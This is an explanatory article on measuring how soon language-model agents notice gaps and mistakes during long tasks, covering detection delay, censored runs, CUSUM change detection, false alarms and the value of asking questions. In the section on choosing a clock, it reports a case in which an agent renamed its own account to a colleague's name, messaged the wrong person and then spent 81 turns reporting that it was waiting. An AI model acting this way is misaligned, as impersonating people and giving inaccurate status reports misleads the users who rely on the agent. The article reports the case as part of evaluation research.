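# Measuring When AI Agents Notice Missing Information and Mistakes During Long Tasks

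## What an evaluation of timing measures

A language-model agent is software in which a large language model works toward a user's goal. The model chooses an action, such as running a command, clicking a button or sending a message, reads the result, and chooses the next action. A step is one action and the observation that follows it. An episode, also called a run or a trajectory, is one attempt at a task, from the user's request to the agent's last action. The software usually logs every step, but most benchmarks score only the end state, such as whether the tests pass. An evaluation of timing uses the log to measure how long the agent worked without a fact it needed, or after a mistake, before it noticed the problem.

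A delay in noticing a problem matters most in long tasks, where more work can come to depend on the missing information or mistake. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) call a task long-horizon when its outcome depends on keeping track of state, respecting dependencies or recovering from problems over repeated interactions, with no minimum number of steps. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) distinguishes a task's horizon, the steps it requires, from the amount of text a model can attend to at once and from what a system remembers between steps. The coding and terminal runs that Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected for *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* average about 30 steps, and the longest reach 200.

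### Why a final score hides timing

This invented example is adapted from an illustration in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026). A company asks an agent for a report on quarterly sales, and the run takes 40 steps. At step 3 the agent assumes calendar quarters, starting in January. At step 8 it opens a file showing that the company's first fiscal quarter runs from February to April, but it keeps building its table. At step 14 it writes that the totals may rest on the wrong quarters, and at step 15 it asks the user, who confirms that the company wants fiscal quarters. The agent has rebuilt the table by step 24, and it emails the report to the board at step 36.

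A benchmark that checks only the finished report gives full marks to this run, to an agent that guessed fiscal quarters at step 3 and never checked, and to an agent that asked at step 2 and built the table once. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) criticize coding benchmarks in general for giving a lucky guess at a missing requirement the same score as asking about it.

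The score can leave out mistakes in the same way. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) graded the process behind 1,136 coding runs that had passed their tests and classed 10.7% of them as "lucky passes". In these runs, the agent had retried blindly, repeatedly broken and fixed the same code, or skipped verification. The share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across models. These figures depend on where the researchers set the cut-off on a composite quality score, so the spread between models is more informative than the 10.7%.

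Many studies of agents report pass@3, the chance that at least one of three attempts at a task succeeds. Allowing several attempts inflates the scores of agents that guess. For example, an agent that chose between calendar and fiscal quarters by coin toss on each attempt, and did everything else right, would have a pass@3 of 0.875.

Trinh and colleagues designed their benchmark to prevent agents from passing by guessing. They removed or obscured only facts that an agent could not find by searching or guessing, and they kept a task only if models that could not ask questions passed it at most 5% of the time. However, their measure of asking is based on which gaps the agent asked about and how many of its questions were relevant, not on the step at which it asked each question.

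### Gaps, mistakes and forecasts

An agent notices a gap when it recognizes that it lacks a fact it needs, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. It usually has to get the fact from the user or from a file it hasn't opened. An agent notices a mistake when it recognizes that something it has already done or concluded is wrong, and it can often fix that alone. A gap becomes a mistake when the agent fills it badly. In the example, the agent has a gap from the start, because nobody told it which quarters to use, and a mistake from step 3, which it would have avoided by asking at step 2.

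*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long desktop tasks, reports both kinds of problem. In weaker runs, the agent submitted an incomplete application when it could have asked the user for the missing financial evidence. Elsewhere in the benchmark, agents noticed that something was wrong but did not change their plan.

Predicting that a run will fail is a different skill from noticing missing information or a mistake. A forecast of a 70% chance of failure doesn't identify what is missing or wrong, and it can be accurate simply because the task is hard. An agent can also notice a mistake, fix it and have good reason to expect success. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) annotated runs by agents working in a command-line terminal and found that the agent had recovered from at least one error in 71% of the successful runs.

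Researchers usually grade forecasts of failure by AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) explains that AUROC is the fraction of failed-successful pairs that the score puts in the right order, so the result depends heavily on which runs are paired.

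Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, show how badly this can mislead. An agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each, and solved one of them nine times and the other once. A predictor that scores every attempt with its task's failure rate, without using anything that happened during the run, has an AUROC of 0.900 across all 20 runs but exactly 0.500 within either task. On a corpus of 80,036 coding runs, a predictor of this sort reached 0.945. A high AUROC pooled over many tasks is therefore not evidence that a predictor detected mistakes.

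### The events in a run

The table lists the terms in the order they usually apply. Commitment is a quantity that grows during the run, and the other terms refer to moments.

| Term | Meaning | In the example | Observed or inferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Onset | The agent makes the mistake, or first acts on an unfounded assumption | Step 3 | Inferred |
| Evidence point | The agent's input first contains something that reveals the gap or contradicts the mistake | Step 8 | The text is in the log; its bearing on the mistake is a judgment |
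| Recognition | The agent first shows that it has noticed, by saying so or by a targeted correction | Step 14 | Observed, if the agent shows it at all |
| Question or report | The agent asks for the fact or flags the problem | Step 15 | Observed |
| Commitment | The extent to which work already done depends on the missing or mistaken item | 7 of the first 14 actions | Inferred |
| Point of no return | After this step, noticing no longer improves the outcome | Step 36, when the email leaves | Inferred |
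| Symptom | The failure becomes visible from outside | None; without the question, the board would have found it | Observed |
| Recovery | The agent has removed the mistake | Step 24 | Observed, against a criterion that someone has to set |

Researchers disagree most about onset, since no line in a log marks it. Rahman and colleagues count a step as an error only if it was wrong on the evidence the agent had at that point. Zhao and colleagues read the whole run and identify in hindsight the error that decided the outcome. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, find the onset by rerunning the agent instead of reading the log. They restart it many times from saved points in the failed run, estimate its chance of success from each point, and put the onset at the first statistically reliable drop in that chance.

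These rules can give different answers for the quarterly report. In hindsight, the trouble starts at step 3. But if the request gave no hint of fiscal quarters, the calendar reading was reasonable when the agent chose it. On Rahman and colleagues' rule, the error then starts only after step 8, when the agent has the file and continues anyway. If this agent nearly always catches such an assumption later, its chance of success barely falls at step 3, so restarting the agent would not reveal an onset at that step.

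How soon evidence of a mistake appears depends on the kind of mistake. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, point out that an execution error, such as a wrong click, shows up in the next observation, whereas a planning or perception error can stay hidden much longer. A command can also fail without printing anything. After one such failure, described by Zhao and colleagues, the agent built a website in the wrong directory. Agents also tend to discover gaps in their information as they work. When Trinh and colleagues removed the tools for exploring a database, leaving Claude Opus 4.6 with only the task description and the ability to ask questions, the share of planted gaps it resolved by asking fell from 61% to 11%.

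Wang and colleagues found evidence contradicting the mistake in 68 of 95 failed runs, and in 32 of those 68 the evidence was already present when the mistake occurred. When the evidence comes first, the delay in noticing should be counted from the mistake, because before then there was no mistake to notice.

In these studies, recognition means visible behavior. A model might register a problem some steps before its output shows any sign of it, and the log records only the later moment. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, label recognition and recovery separately because 172 of the 725 recoveries in their data had no identifiable moment of recognition. For example, they describe an agent that keeps switching between two product pages after it has all the facts it needs, then selects the right product. They count a recovery when the particular error is gone, while Rahman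 and colleagues count one only when the run goes on to solve the whole task, so the two studies' recovery rates aren't comparable.

Voicing a doubt is also different from acting on it. The agent in the example asks its question one step after voicing its doubt, but in 14 of the runs that Wang and colleagues read, an agent expressed uncertainty and nobody followed up.

Commitment and the point of no return both depend on what would have happened otherwise. Gulati and colleagues define commitment as the fraction of actions so far that causally depend on the missing item, which is 0.5 at step 14 of the example. They define the point of no return for a group of tasks, as the latest moment at which supplying the missing item still gives statistically significantly better results than never supplying it. Shen and colleagues define it for a single run, as the step from which they can say with 95%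 confidence that the agent's chance of success stays below 15%. Measuring one run this way took 331 restarts on average. Zhao and colleagues mark the step after which they saw no correct recovery, and call the error only "empirically" unrecoverable. These three points have similar names, but their values aren't interchangeable.

### Eleven steps or six

Detection latency is the number of steps from the start of the trouble to the agent's recognition of it. The agent in the example took 14 − 3 = 11 steps counted from onset, or 14 − 8 = 6 counted from the evidence point. Hu and colleagues count from onset, measuring from the root cause to the step at which the model becomes aware of the error.

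The 11 steps measure exposure, which is how long the agent kept building the company's report on the wrong basis. This is the right number for estimating wasted work. It is an unfair measure of the agent's attention, because during the first five steps nothing the agent had read contradicted its assumption. The remaining six steps are a fair measure, because the agent kept adding up calendar quarters when the fiscal quarters were in its input.

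The first five steps should not be excused altogether, however, because the agent could have asked before it assumed anything, or opened the file sooner. If the word "quarterly" in the request should already have raised the question, the evidence of a gap was there from the start. A score that counts only from the evidence point also favors an agent that never opens the file, because that agent never sees the evidence and so records no delay. Reporting both figures guards against this. Neither figure exists for a mistake that the agent never notices, so such runs need separate treatment.

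### Choosing a clock

Steps are convenient because every log has them, but they vary in size. Zhao and colleagues count a turn, with one piece of reasoning and one action, as a step, while Gulati and colleagues count each tool call and each message. An agent that bundles five commands into one call will seem to notice a problem sooner than an agent that runs them separately. Tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, track the amount of computation more closely, and a waiting user cares about wall time.

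For harm, it makes more sense to count the actions that affect anything outside the agent's own workspace, especially irreversible ones. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes but made only two external changes. Noticing the mistake at action 30 instead of action 90 would have saved time and tokens, but both changes had already been made by then. The quarterly report is a milder case because at step 14 the agent had done nothing irreversible, and the email was still 22 steps away.

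Researchers often divide the delay by the length of the run to compare tasks of different sizes, but a mistake can itself lengthen the run. The 11-step delay is 27.5% of the 40-step episode. Suppose a second agent makes the same assumption and notices it at the same step, but repairs the table so inefficiently that its run takes 80 steps. Its delay is about 14% of the run, so it appears twice as prompt only because its repair took longer. Wang and colleagues remark that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into eighty. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) compared 19 coding agents and found that, for every one, failed runs were longer than successful runs, by 14% to 112%. Part of that gap arises because agents fail more on hard tasks, which take longer anyway. Whatever the cause, dividing by run length makes delays look smaller in failed runs.

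Gulati and colleagues avoid this in their main experiment by dividing by the average length of runs in which the same model had all the information from the start. If a fully informed agent needs 30 steps for the sales report, both delays come to 37%. In a companion study, where agents could ask at any point, they recorded the first question as a share of the actual run, then compared the two sets of figures. If the missing fact made those runs longer, a question asked 43% of the way through would fall above 43% on the scale used in the main experiment.

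Measuring time as a share of the run has another drawback for raising an alarm while the agent is still working, because the final length is not yet known. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measures confidence at every tenth of the completed run. This is fine for describing how a signal develops, but the halfway mark cannot be identified during a live run. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues count turns for this reason. However, short runs drop out as the turn count rises. In their largest corpus, 79,929 runs were available at turn 2 and only 35,554 at turn 20. To check whether the signal gets stronger or only the mix of runs changes, they also follow a fixed group of runs that all lasted at least ten turns.

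## Scoring detection delay when some mistakes are never noticed

Average detection latency can rank agents in the wrong order if it leaves out the runs in which the agent never notices its mistake.

In an invented example, two agents each make one mistake in each of ten runs, and researchers watch every run for 20 steps after the mistake. Agent A notices five of its mistakes, after 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 steps. Agent B notices eight, after 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 steps. Among noticed mistakes, the mean delay is 1.8 steps for A and 5.5 for B, so A looks about three times as fast. But these means leave out the mistakes that were still unnoticed at step 20, five for A and two for B. If each of those counts as 20 steps, the mean is 10.9 for A and 8.4 for B.

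Statisticians call the runs without a detection censored, because we know only that the true delay exceeds 20 steps. The capped mean measures how many of the first 20 steps after a mistake the agent spent, on average, without noticing it, rather than the full delay.

A cumulative detection curve gives more detail by plotting the share of mistakes the agent has noticed by each step after onset. A's curve reaches 20% at step 1, 40% at step 2 and 50% at step 3, then stays flat. B's curve reaches 10% at step 2 and rises 10 points a step to 80% at step 9, then stays flat. The curves meet at step 6, and B's is higher from step 7 onward.

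The capped mean equals the area above the curve, up to the cap, so the choice of cap can change which agent scores better. With a cap of 10 steps, A has the lower mean delay, at 5.9 steps compared with 6.4 for B. With any cap of 12 steps or more, B has the lower mean. A is the better agent if mistakes usually lead to something irreversible within five steps, and B is better if there is more time. Researchers should therefore choose the cap before they see the results and base that choice on the task.

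### Runs that stop at different points

All the runs above lasted 20 steps after the mistake, but real runs stop at different points. Suppose that for two of A's five unnoticed mistakes, a step limit ended the run one step later. Counting these as misses is harsh because A had only one step to notice them, but dropping them loses the information that A did not notice during that step.

The Kaplan–Meier estimate, which medical researchers use when patients leave a study early, counts each run until the agent notices the mistake or the run ends. If *n* runs reach a step with the mistake still unnoticed, and the agent notices it in *d* of them at that step, the share still unnoticed is 1 − *d*/*n*. Multiplying these shares from the first step through step *t* estimates the chance that a mistake is still unnoticed after step *t*.

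At step 1, A notices the mistake in two of ten runs, leaving 8/10 unnoticed. The two short runs then end. A notices two of the remaining six mistakes at step 2, leaving 4/6, and one of the remaining four at step 3, leaving 3/4. The product is 8/10 × 4/6 × 3/4 = 0.4, so A notices an estimated 60% of its mistakes within three steps. Counting the short runs as misses would give 50%, and excluding them would give 62.5%. The area above the new curve gives a mean delay of 9.1 steps, with delays capped at 20.

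Miyagawa and Ebihara (2026), in *Accurate Evaluation of Quickest Changepoint Detectors via Non-parametric Survival Analysis*, applied this method to automatic change detectors. They proved that cutting sequences short biases the mean delay downward, and that averaging over detected changes alone is at least as biased as the Kaplan–Meier estimate. They also compared the two on 51,326 smartphone recordings of activities such as walking and sitting, each 1 to 54,401 readings long. The average over detected changes became unstable for cautious detectors because they made few detections.

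Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, drew Kaplan–Meier curves for language-model agents from 84,540 runs of a game with at most 20 steps. They measured how many steps passed before an agent gave up a larger later reward for a smaller immediate one. In more than 80% of runs, the agent never did. Those runs all lasted the full 20 steps, so the Kaplan–Meier estimate at each step is just the share of runs in which the agent had not yet made that choice.

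The method is valid only if runs that stop early would otherwise have produced detections at the same rate as the others. This is plausible when a step limit or a server crash ends the run, but wrong when the agent ends it. If A's two short runs ended because A submitted its faulty work, it had no later steps in which to notice the mistake, and the correct share is 50%, not 60%. A study should count such runs as permanent misses and treat runs as censored only when something other than the agent cut them off. Miyagawa and Ebihara warn that the bias increases sharply when sequences tend to stop just before a detection would have occurred. No version of the method can estimate delays longer than the longest observation without further assumptions.

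### Quickest change detection

An agent could get a perfect detection curve by announcing at every step that something may be wrong. Delay therefore means little without a measure of false alarms. Quickest change detection is the branch of statistics that deals with the trade-off between delay and false alarms, and it has long been used in factory quality control.

In the basic form of the problem, a monitor receives one observation at a time. The observations follow one probability distribution until some unknown moment, and another after it. The monitor has to raise an alarm soon after the change, using only the observations received so far. In an agent's run, the change corresponds to the onset of a mistake and the alarm to its recognition.

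The expected detection delay is the mean number of observations between the change and the alarm. The average run length to false alarm is the mean number of observations before an alarm when nothing has changed. An average run length of 100 means one false alarm per 100 observations. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a history of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, E. S. Page proposed this measure of false alarms in 1954. Page measured delay only for a change that is present from the start.

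The delay can also depend on when the change comes and on what the monitor received beforehand. Lorden therefore defined a worst-case delay as the mean delay for the least favorable moment of change and the least favorable history before it. Moshe Pollak's alternative also takes the least favorable moment, but averages over the histories that had not yet set off an alarm. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) point out in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* that Lorden's delay is always at least as large as Pollak's.

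Page also invented the best-known detection rule, CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. It works as follows:

1. Score each new observation by the logarithm of how much more likely it is after the change than before it.
2. Add the score to a running total, and reset the total to zero if it falls below zero.
3. Raise the alarm when the total reaches a chosen threshold.

Suppose an agent's tool calls return errors 10% of the time when the agent is on track and 50% of the time after it makes a certain mistake. An error is five times as likely after the mistake, so it scores ln 5 ≈ 1.6. A successful call scores ln(0.5/0.9) ≈ −0.6. In the run below, the agent makes the mistake at step 6.

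| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool call | works | error | works | works | works | error | works | error | error |
| Score | −0.6 | 1.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 1.6 | −0.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Running total | 0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 4.2 |

With a threshold of 3, the alarm goes off at step 9, three steps after the mistake. A threshold of 2.5 sets it off one step earlier, but a threshold of 1.5 produces a false alarm at step 2, because one stray error is enough to reach it. Without the reset, a long stretch of successful calls would push the total far below zero, and later errors would first have to cancel that out. With the reset, the total never falls below zero, so the least favorable history for CUSUM is one that leaves the total at exactly zero when the change comes.

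Raising the threshold lengthens the delay roughly in proportion, but lengthens the time between false alarms exponentially. Lorden proved that, when false alarms are rare, no rule can have a worst-case delay much below ln(*run length*)/*D*, and CUSUM approaches this limit. Here *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average score per observation after the change. In the tool example *D* is 0.51, so one false alarm per 100 steps means a delay of about 9 steps, and one per 1,000 steps means about 13.5.

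These figures are only approximate for runs as short as an agent's, but they still show how hard the problem is when the evidence is weak. A monitor with one false alarm per 100 steps would interrupt about a quarter of clean 30-step runs.

### Hallucinations, failing tools and stale memories

Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, used this theory to study how soon a monitor can detect that a language model has started hallucinating. The test data were 2,700 generated texts in which human annotators had marked every hallucinated passage, and 943 texts had at least one. The monitor used 33 measurements per token and had to raise an alarm after the first hallucinated token. Itkin estimated *D* at about 3.5 per token. At one false alarm per 100 tokens, the minimum delay is then (ln 100)/3.5 ≈ 1.3 tokens. A different estimate of *D* gives 1.6 tokens.

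Actual detectors were much slower. The fastest, a small neural network combined with CUSUM, took 11.5 tokens on average, compared with 30.8 for a linear classifier that judged each token separately. But these averages include only the hallucinations that each detector caught, and the network caught just 24%. When Itkin added a penalty for misses, the delay was 56 to 66 tokens.

The same problem arose with agents A and B. A more flexible classifier, which also judged each token separately, took 17.9 tokens but caught 40% of the hallucinations. The network's lead of about six tokens therefore doesn't show that it is the better monitor. The penalty for misses also has a weakness. Itkin set it to the number of tokens left in the text, so a miss near the end adds almost nothing to the score, and the figures of 56 to 66 tokens depend on how long these particular texts were.

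Itkin also explains why it is misleading to measure false alarms by the share of clean documents that set off an alarm. A text in this collection has about 120 tokens, and the monitor can misfire at any of them. Keeping the false-alarm rate at 1% per document therefore requires a rate of about 0.01% per token. If false alarms are independent, a monitor with a 1% rate per token would misfire on about 70% of clean texts of that length. The same monitor looks worse on long documents than on short ones. For agents, the rate per run is still worth reporting because it measures how often users will be interrupted needlessly, but readers need the length of the clean runs to interpret it.

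*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (Anand and Singh, 2026) uses a simulation to show how detection delay depends on the strength of the evidence. In the simulation, several agents share a tool that is either healthy or degraded, and a controller receives only an unreliable warning signal. The signal appears 2% of the time when the tool is healthy. Anand and Singh varied how often it appears when the tool is degraded, from 30% to 99%, and counted the observations until the controller's estimated probability of degradation reached 90%. The mean delay over 200 simulated runs fell from 5.07 observations with the weakest signal to 1.03 with the strongest.

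The direction agrees with Lorden's bound, but the delays make detection look better than it is. The controller starts with a 50% probability that the tool is degraded, so even with the weakest signal, a warning at the first observation raises that probability to 94%. Anand and Singh did not measure false alarms, and say that a deployment decision would need that measurement. On delay alone, an alarm that always went off at the first observation would beat every setting they tested, with a delay of 1.

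*Many Steps into One* (Zhou, Rong and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that store solutions and reuse them. A stored solution goes stale when the facts behind it change. Some memory systems decide whether to keep a solution by counting its successes and failures equally, which amounts to a badly tuned CUSUM. If the failure rate rises from 5% to 25%, successes still outnumber failures by three to one, so the count keeps moving in the solution's favor. Giving each failure seven times the weight of a success fixes this, because the weighted total of failures minus successes then tends to fall while the solution is good and rise once it is stale.

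Zhou and colleagues tested such counters on 156 stale solutions from five language models. Two counters modeled on existing systems left about half of the stale solutions in use at the end of the test, while a CUSUM with properly weighted scores left 2%. The Kaplan–Meier mean delay, capped at 10,000 uses, was about 4,000 uses for the counters and 67 for the CUSUM. The counters had no reset, so failures first had to cancel the credit built up by successes before the change. Equal weighting was not the main problem, because most of these solutions had become wrong nearly all the time.

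### What a timing report must contain

A report on how quickly agents notice mistakes needs at least these four items:

- The share of all mistakes that the agent noticed within *k* steps, for one or more values of *k* chosen in advance.
- The mean delay over all mistakes, with the cap, and with the number of runs that ended before it and why they ended.
- The number of false alarms on clean runs, together with the length of those runs.
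- The clock, such as steps, tokens or external actions, and whether it starts at onset or at the evidence point.

The share of mistakes noticed within *k* steps and the mean delay can rank monitors differently. *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection* (2026) scores detectors by their chance of raising an alarm within a fixed window after the change. Xie and colleagues note that if the window is a single observation, the best rule is a Shewhart chart, which uses only the current observation. CUSUM is better for worst-case mean delay because it accumulates weak evidence over time.

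A short detection delay can be misleading when a detector raises many false alarms. In *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026) trained pairs of simulated agents and changed the reward rule after 20,000 episodes. They ran each detector on three training runs. The fastest detector flagged the change after 104 episodes on average, and their own took 251. But the fastest had already raised about 298 alarms before the change, or one every 67 episodes. If those alarms came at random, the next one would arrive about 67 episodes after any given moment, so a delay of 104 is no evidence that the detector responded to the change. Their own detector had raised only about 11 alarms by then, so its delay of 251 is much less likely to be luck. A third detector caught the change in only one run, after 18,424 episodes, and the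 paper reports "1/3 detected" next to that delay.

Detection times for robot monitors need the same accompanying figures, and Ask-F1, HiL-Bench's untimed score for an agent's questions, cannot replace them.

### Where the theory doesn't fit agents

An agent looking for its own mistakes has a great deal of influence over what it observes, unlike the monitor in the standard theory. In the sales report example, an agent that opens the file on fiscal quarters gets strong evidence of its mistake, while one that keeps formatting its own table gets none, however long it works. The evidence per step, *D*, therefore depends on the agent's behavior as well as on the mistake, so Lorden's bound no longer gives a fixed minimum delay for that mistake. A short delay might mean that the agent checks its work well, or only that the task happened to lead it to the right file.

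In statistics, *Round Robin Active Sequential Change Detection for Dependent Multi-Channel Data* (2024) addresses part of this problem. Its detector chooses which sources to observe, and the worst-case delay accounts for that choice. But an agent can also alter the sources, for example by overwriting the file that would have exposed its mistake. Anand and Singh rule this out in their simulation by assuming that checking the work doesn't affect later errors or signals.

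The timing of a mistake also depends on the observations, since an agent may go wrong because of something it has just read, such as a confusing error message. Moustakides (2008), in *Sequential change detection revisited*, shows that Pollak's measure of delay assumes the change is unrelated to what the monitor has observed, whereas Lorden's does not. Lorden's measure therefore fits agents better, even though it looks more pessimistic. Moustakides also cautions that simulations with arbitrarily timed changes favor detectors that assume the timing is independent of the observations. The same concern applies to experiments that plant a fault at a random step of an agent's run, because real mistakes cluster where the task is confusing.

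Successive observations also tend to be similar, while the simplest formulas are built for independent observations. In Itkin's data, the network's scores for neighboring tokens had a correlation of 0.94. The measured delay was 11.5 tokens, compared with 5.9 predicted by the formula for independent observations and about 126 predicted by a standard correction for correlation.

Xu, He and colleagues met the same difficulty in *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), where they used CUSUM to detect when a model has settled on an answer and can stop reasoning. They cite a proof that detectors of this type still find a shift in the average when observations are moderately dependent. This suggests that the alarm will eventually go off, but not how soon or how often it will go off falsely. Researchers monitoring an agent therefore have to measure the false alarm rate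 on clean runs, because they cannot safely calculate it from the threshold.

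## Models of what a late discovery costs

An 11-step delay wastes a lot of work if the agent has to redo everything it did in those steps, but almost none if it spent them reading files it needed anyway. Detection latency is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires a model that assigns a penalty to wasted steps, questions and repairs.

### What an answer is worth

Ronald Howard, a decision analyst at Stanford, introduced the theory of the value of information in 1966. In this theory, information is worth how much better you expect a decision to turn out if you have the information before deciding. *The Value of Information in War* gives the example of a day with a 10% chance of heavy rain that would ruin a $500 suit. Going out without an umbrella therefore costs $50 on average. If an umbrella costs $20, the best choice without a forecast is to buy one. With a perfect forecast,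 you would buy one only if rain was coming, at an average cost of $2, so the forecast is worth $18.

Information that wouldn't change the decision is worth nothing. An agent that was going to use fiscal quarters anyway gains nothing by asking about them. A question is worth asking if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

Much of that burden falls on the user, and it depends on when the interruption comes. In *If Not Now, When?* (2004), Adamczyk and Bailey used a full-screen pop-up with a question about a news story to interrupt 16 students who were editing text, summarizing videos or searching the web. The students found the interruption 56% less annoying just after they finished a subtask than in the middle of one, but their ratings of their own performance did not differ significantly. Speed can also be a poor measure of the burden. Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008), whom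 Gulati and colleagues cite on badly timed interruptions, reported that interrupted people worked faster but under more stress.

An agent usually can't see what its user is doing, so it can't choose when to interrupt as precisely as these experimenters did. It can still combine several questions into one message. While it waits for a reply, it can either stop, which delays the result, or continue on its best guess, which may add to the work that has to be redone.

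### Why the earliest question is not always the best

Suppose that asking a question incurs a loss of 3 units, a wrong assumption wastes 1 unit per step, and each step of exploration has a 20% chance of revealing the answer without a question. If *p* is the probability that the assumption is wrong, exploring for one step and then asking if the answer hasn't turned up has an expected loss of *p* + 0.8 × 3. This is 2.7 when *p* is 0.3, so waiting is better than asking now, and 3.2 when *p* is 0.8, so asking now is better. The break-even point is 0.6, because one step of exploration reduces the expected loss from asking by 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 units.

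Because these numbers are fixed, the agent faces the same choice at every step, so if it should wait once, it should never ask. At *p* = 0.3, the agent takes five steps on average to find the answer by exploring, and wastes only 1.5 units.

Asking later becomes the best choice when the costs change during the run. For example, the waste might grow by 1 unit each step as more work depends on the assumption. At *p* = 0.3, the expected waste is then 0.3 units in the first step, 0.6 in the second and 0.9 in the third, so the agent should explore for one or two steps and then ask. The user might instead be one step away from a natural break, when a question would cost only 2 units. Waiting for the break then costs 2.4 units even at *p* = 0.8, less than asking now.

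An irreversible action has the opposite effect. If the next step sends an email, and a wrong email would mean a loss of 100 units, the agent should ask first even if it is 95% sure of its assumption, because the expected loss from sending is 5 units and the loss from asking is 3.

These calculations assume that the agent has a reasonable estimate of *p*. An agent that hasn't noticed the gap behaves as if *p* were zero, so it never asks. The model can therefore help determine when an agent should ask about a gap it knows of, but it doesn't cover whether the agent notices the gap.

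### How much value a late answer keeps

Gulati and colleagues propose an upper limit on what an answer is worth at step *t*:

VOI(*t*) ≤ VOI(0) · (1 − *C*(*t*))

VOI(0) is the improvement from receiving the missing fact before the first step, and VOI(*t*) is the improvement from receiving it at step *t*. *C*(*t*) is the commitment, the fraction of actions so far that depend on the missing fact. The argument is that nobody can undo those actions, so a late answer can improve only the rest of the work. Commitment is expected to build up fastest when the agent doesn't know the goal, because the goal shapes every later action, and more slowly when the agent lacks an input, such as a data file, that only some steps use.

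The quarterly sales report shows two problems with this bound. At step 14 the commitment is 0.5, so under the bound an answer should keep at most half of its value. But the agent rebuilt the table by step 24 and produced a correct report, which it would not have done without the answer. The delay added about nine steps of rebuilding.

The other problem is that *C*(*t*) is a share of the actions *so far*. If the first action depends on the missing fact, commitment is 1 after that action, and the upper bound on the answer's value is zero even though nearly all the work lies ahead. If the agent's next action doesn't depend on the fact, commitment falls and the bound rises, even though the answer would come later. Measuring commitment as a share of the whole task's work would avoid both results.

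The premise that committed work cannot be undone also conflicts with Gulati and colleagues' data. On coding tasks, agents that received the missing goal 90% of the way through had a pass@3 of 0.71, compared with 0.46 if they never received it and 0.83 if they had it from the start. Receiving the goal late therefore gave about two-thirds of the improvement that having it from the start did. Under the bound, this is possible only if no more than a third of the actions by then depended on the goal. Code is easier to rewrite than most things, though, and the figure comes from only 21 combinations of task and model.

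*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the difficulty of undoing work contributes to failure. Agents attempted 82 engineering tasks, each with several requirements. Whenever an agent submitted its work, the test software described the first requirement the work failed to meet. The agents therefore didn't have to notice that something was wrong, only find the cause and fix it.

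An agent running on GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of the tasks when it could only continue from its current state. It completed 87.8% when it could also rewind to an earlier point, restoring its files and its context (the record of the run that the model reads) while keeping a note of what it had learned. Zhuang and colleagues also restarted 50 runs that had failed repeatedly, each from its final state. Continuing succeeded in 8% of them, and rewinding succeeded in 30%.

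Continuing can fail even after the agent knows about the mistake. In one case, a wrong setting had overwritten six deliberately malformed test files with valid ones. The agent that continued made new malformed files, which the software correctly rejected, but the task failed because their contents didn't match the originals. The agent that rewound got the originals back and met every requirement.

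Rewinding only part of the state can be worse than not rewinding at all. When the system restored the agent's context but not the files, the success rate dropped to 43.9%. The system also can't reverse anything outside the agent's workspace, such as a network request.

Agents can often repair committed work without such a system, though. *MarkovSim* (2026) describes 18 runs in which agents built computer simulations in stages, checking each stage before moving on. Eight faults passed these checks and were found only later. Each took about two rounds to repair. Seven repairs succeeded, and the eighth damaged the simulation and ended the run.

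An agent may also lose the evidence it needs for a repair. Hu and colleagues trained agents that operate a desktop computer to recover from faults. They recovered from some faults up to 15 steps back, but from none 20 or more steps back. Before training, the agents tended to patch the symptoms once the screenshots showing the original mistake had dropped out of their memory.

A more realistic estimate of a late answer's value therefore starts from VOI(0) and subtracts the effort of redoing the dependent work and any irreversible harm. Both usually grow with delay, but how fast depends on the task, since one irreversible action can matter more than fifty edits to a draft.

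### Compounding with and without repair

If an agent has a 2% chance of making an error at each step and never repairs any, the chance that a run is still free of errors after *N* steps is 0.98^*N*. That is 36% after 50 steps and 13% after 100.

Now suppose the agent also has a 30% chance at each step of repairing an existing error. Within about ten steps, runs recover about as often as they go wrong, and the share of runs without an error settles at 0.30/(0.30 + 0.02), or about 94%, however long the runs continue.

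A 30% repair rate means that an error lasts 3.3 steps on average. The model therefore shows directly what slow detection costs, because an agent generally can't repair an error before it notices it. With one new error per 50 clean steps, the clean share is 50/(50 + *L*), where *L* is the average number of steps an error lasts:

| Average life of an error | Runs that are clean at a late step |
| --- | --- |
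| 3.3 steps | 94% |
| 10 steps | 83% |
| 25 steps | 67% |
| 50 steps | 50% |

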